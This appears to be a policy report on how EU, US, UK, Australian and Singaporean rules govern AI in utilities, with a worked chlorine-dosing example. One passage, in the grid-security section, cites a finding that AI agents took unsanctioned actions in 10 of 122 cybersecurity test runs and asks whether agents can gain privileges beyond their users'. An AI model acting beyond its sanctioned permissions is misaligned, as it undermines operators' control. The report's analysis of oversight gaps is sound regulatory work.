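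Under NIS2, an operator's management must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee them. The measures have to cover backups, suppliers, staff training and the secure purchase and maintenance of systems. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

If an intruder corrupted a pressure detector's training data, NIS2 would require the utility to have had reasonable protection for its archive and to report the intrusion if it was significant. The AI Act would require the vendor to have built in some resistance to poisoning. If a drifting gauge did the same damage, NIS2 might still apply, because its definition of an incident does not require an attacker. But NIS2 has no rule on how representative the training data should be or how often a model may be wrong. Until December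 2027, a European utility can therefore comply with NIS2 and still run a model that nobody has tested in a cold winter.

### American guidance and the NIST framework

The joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 has four principles. Operators should:

1. understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers can build it securely;
2. consider whether there is a good case for each use of AI in OT;
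3. establish governance and testing, so that somebody is responsible for the system;
4. build in oversight and fail-safe measures.

The agencies "encourage" operators to act on these principles, but nobody inspects utilities for compliance or fines them for ignoring the advice. The guidance lists regulation among the risks of AI, because an AI system cannot easily provide the audit trail of decisions that the law may require.

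NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions. For the AI pump scheduler, the water company would name a person responsible for it (govern), write down what it controls and who could be harmed (map), test how often it fails (measure), and decide which risks to reduce or accept (manage). The framework covers all kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots, so it contains little about equipment such as pumps or circuit breakers.

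NIST plans to fill this gap with a profile for critical infrastructure. In their concept note of April 2026, Sheh and Stanley describe guidance that would account for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources. It would also give operators and vendors shared definitions, so that a utility could state its requirements in terms a developer can act on. They mention predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. They invite contributions from industry but give no date for a draft.

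### Do grid-security rules catch a model update?

Electricity is an exception in the United States because its main security standards are mandatory. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards bind the owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, and regulators can fine those who break them. The standards are written for computer systems in general, and whether they cover a change to an AI model depends largely on where the model runs.

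The CIP standards cover systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, which would normally exclude a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand. For the more important systems, CIP-010 has long relied on a baseline, a record of details such as installed software, versions, open network ports and security patches. The utility has to authorise any change to the baseline and check that the change has not weakened the system's security controls.

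A utility has to follow this procedure when a vendor delivers a new model as a software update for a control-room server, because the version number changes. But if the model runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor can replace it without altering anything in the baseline. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, adds that a vendor may switch on an AI feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to new data. Either change may bypass the utility's approval process.

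Even when CIP-010 applies, the checks it requires are about security. A model update that made forecasts worse but left every password and port unchanged could pass them all. To catch such an update, a utility has to add its own accuracy tests and require its vendors to announce every model change.

AI agents raise a similar difficulty with access. CIP-004 covers staff training and who may use critical systems. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber asks whether an agent can inherit the privileges of the employee who uses it, or gain greater ones. The concern is realistic. In an August 2026 report cited by Ampyx Cyber, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, though none of these involved a utility.

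### Montana's law and New York's inquiry

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing. It also requires anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control a critical infrastructure facility, even partly, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider NIST's framework or another recognised one, and a plan made under federal requirements counts as compliance.

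This duty is weak in several ways. The operator does not have to write the policy until after it has deployed the system, and the act sets no deadline. Nor does the act require the operator to test anything or show the policy to a regulator, and it sets no penalty. Most chatbots are exempt. The act defines a critical AI system as one that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", but does not define that phrase. In other American AI laws it usually means a decision about a person, such as whether to give them a loan or a job, so it is unclear whether opening a valve qualifies.

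The original version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) would have required a fallback that could keep the facility running without the AI, with annual reviews and tests. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, legislators also removed a requirement that operators be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The dropped requirements were more valuable than those that remained, because a working fallback protects the public more directly than a written policy does.

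New York began by collecting information. In September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered utilities to submit inventories of their AI use by November 16. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will also have to report twice a year and say what kind of model each system uses, such as generative AI or older machine learning. The commission will compare the utilities' policies with common frameworks for governing AI.

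The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about any utility's systems, although some headlines called it an audit. In it, regulators raised concerns including "misconfiguration errors, cybersecurity attacks, and functional brittleness", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told a journalist in a short statement that it used AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. None of these is obviously closed-loop control, but the list may be incomplete.

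### The United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore

The UK has no AI law for infrastructure. Its 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations require operators of essential services to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. For drinking water, they apply to suppliers serving at least 200,000 people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and some critical suppliers. A few AI vendors could be covered as critical suppliers, but selling AI would not in itself bring a company under the rules.

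Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires many operators to maintain a risk management programme that covers cyber and supply-chain hazards. Among water utilities, it applies to those with at least 100,000 connections. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) says operators must report significant cyber incidents, including those that involve AI. Operators can largely choose how to manage the risks, but CISC "strongly encouraged" them to consider NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

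Singapore's Cybersecurity Act lets the government designate individual computer systems as critical, including those in energy, water and transport. The owners of these systems must follow a binding code of practice, assess their risks every year, commission an audit at least every two years and report incidents. The country's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, but these are voluntary.

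### A water utility buys a system that sets chemical doses

Suppose the water company wants an AI system to set its chlorine dose every few minutes. Too little chlorine lets bacteria survive, and too much can make people ill. The town uses about 720 cubic metres of water a day, enough for roughly 3,000 people, and the company has five operators.

In the EU, this company would be too small for NIS2, and its dosing system would not be high-risk under point 2, unless its government had designated the company as critical. The company would also be below the British and Australian thresholds. Montana's act has no size limit, so its modest duty might apply if the treatment works met the state's definition of a critical facility.

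Now suppose the buyer is a designated utility serving a large European city. The Commission's two water examples are a pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, and neither establishes whether a dosing system is a safety component. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger health or property. A dosing system seems to meet both tests, since disinfection is meant to protect people and a wrong dose could poison them.

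But the Commission's test for infrastructure focuses on physical integrity, and chlorine protects customers rather than pipes. A vendor might also make its product sound like an optimiser by describing it as a way to save chemicals. The traffic-light example suggests that dosing is high-risk, because the system the Commission included there controls a process whose failure could hurt people. A designated utility should probably assume that dosing is high-risk and write the Act's requirements into its contract.

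A backup might change the answer, but the utility would need to check what it does. An independent meter that stops the dosing pump when chlorine is too high protects against an overdose, but stopping the pump makes things worse if the AI is dosing too little. To cover both failures, the backup must also be able to restore a safe minimum dose.

The table shows what the main regimes would ask of this city utility, or of a similar one in the United States or Australia:

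| Regime | Oversight | Data | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if dosing is high-risk | Vendor builds in override and stop; utility assigns trained staff with authority | Vendor uses representative training data; utility checks the inputs it controls | Vendor tests before sale, against measures it has set in advance |
| NIS2 | Management oversees cybersecurity | Security of data and suppliers; no rule on the quality of training data | Utility checks that its security measures work |
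| US drinking-water law | No rule on supervising AI | Utility measures chlorine and keeps records | Tests of the water, not of the model |
| Joint guidance (voluntary) | People stay involved in active control | Utility protects its data and limits the vendor's use of it | Tests away from the plant first |
| Montana | Whatever the utility's policy provides | Same | Same |
| Australia | Human oversight advised | Utility must manage supply-chain hazards | Ongoing evaluation advised |

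American drinking-water law regulates the result of chlorine dosing, so it applies whether a person or an AI sets the dose. If the water comes from a river or lake, the chlorine level entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Systems serving more than 3,300 people must measure the level continuously. Smaller ones may instead take between one and four samples a day, so a town of 3,000 could go several hours without noticing that its AI had stopped dosing.

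Overdoses are harder to catch under this law because the federal maximum for chlorine, 4 milligrams per litre, is averaged over a year. If an AI fault raised the level to 20 milligrams per litre for a whole day, and it was 1 milligram on every other day, the true yearly average would be only about 1.05. The fault would not by itself break the annual limit. Regulators have emergency powers for such cases, but the utility would still need its own alarm and cut-off.

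### Binding AI rules or existing sector rules?

Supporters of binding rules can point to the 2003 blackout. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and the official investigation found that FirstEnergy had violated several of them. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress authorised this in 2005, and the standards became enforceable in 2007. This is good evidence that a utility may neglect voluntary standards even when a failure could affect millions of people. It is weaker evidence for rules specific to AI, because the alarm software that failed did not use AI.

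The case for AI-specific rules rests more on gaps in the existing rules. CIP-010 can miss a new model, and NIS2 does not cover the quality of training data. New York's regulators had to order utilities to list their AI systems, which suggests that ordinary oversight had not given them complete information. Pendleton and colleagues' warning about the cost of delay is another reason to act early.

The AI Act is a strong example for those who prefer existing rules, because the EU set a deadline before the standards were ready and then had to postpone it by 16 months. A detailed rule can also become outdated, or apply to the wrong systems because it defines AI too broadly or too narrowly. A limit on chlorine avoids this problem because it applies whether the cause is a faulty model, a broken valve or a tired operator. Ampyx Cyber argues that utilities can govern AI agents largely with their existing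 staff and controls, but it also describes changes that those controls can miss.

Sector rules can be hard to strengthen, however. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water-industry associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. Regulators' powers under existing water law may therefore not extend to computers.

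No published study appears to compare failures under the two approaches, and the AI Act's infrastructure duties have not yet applied anywhere. The evidence favours binding duties over purely voluntary measures, but it does not show that those duties require a separate AI law. A regulator could add a few requirements to existing sector rules, such as an inventory of AI systems, notice of every model change and regular tests of the fallback. These would close the clearest gaps without depending on unfinished technical standards. They would not ensure that a vendor trained its model on good data, and a utility can hardly check this for itself, so the case for vendor rules like those in the AI Act is stronger for training data.

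### What small operators can manage

Most of the binding regimes exempt small operators, partly because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an outside assessment of an AI system costs €50,000, a utility with 200,000 households would pay 25 cents per household, while one with 1,200 would pay about €42. The small utility might reasonably decide to skip the assessment or not use the AI system.

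The exemptions cover many utilities. A 2018 US law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated equipment, and to review the assessment every five years. The threshold exempts roughly four-fifths of the country's community water systems. These smaller systems are less likely than larger ones to employ someone who can question a vendor's claims.

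The EU eases some requirements for smaller companies, and Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus extends simpler documentation and other concessions to somewhat larger ones. These concessions help small vendors more than small utilities. Sheh and Stanley want NIST's profile to include practical steps for organisations at any level of AI expertise. Such steps would be more useful to a company with five operators, if the profile is short enough for them to read.

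Small utilities may also benefit from rules that do not cover them. A vendor that sells dosing systems to designated European utilities will eventually have to prepare instructions, accuracy figures and a description of how people can override the system. It has little reason to build a separate product for everyone else. A small water company, in Europe or elsewhere, can ask for the same documents before it buys and consider another supplier if the vendor refuses.
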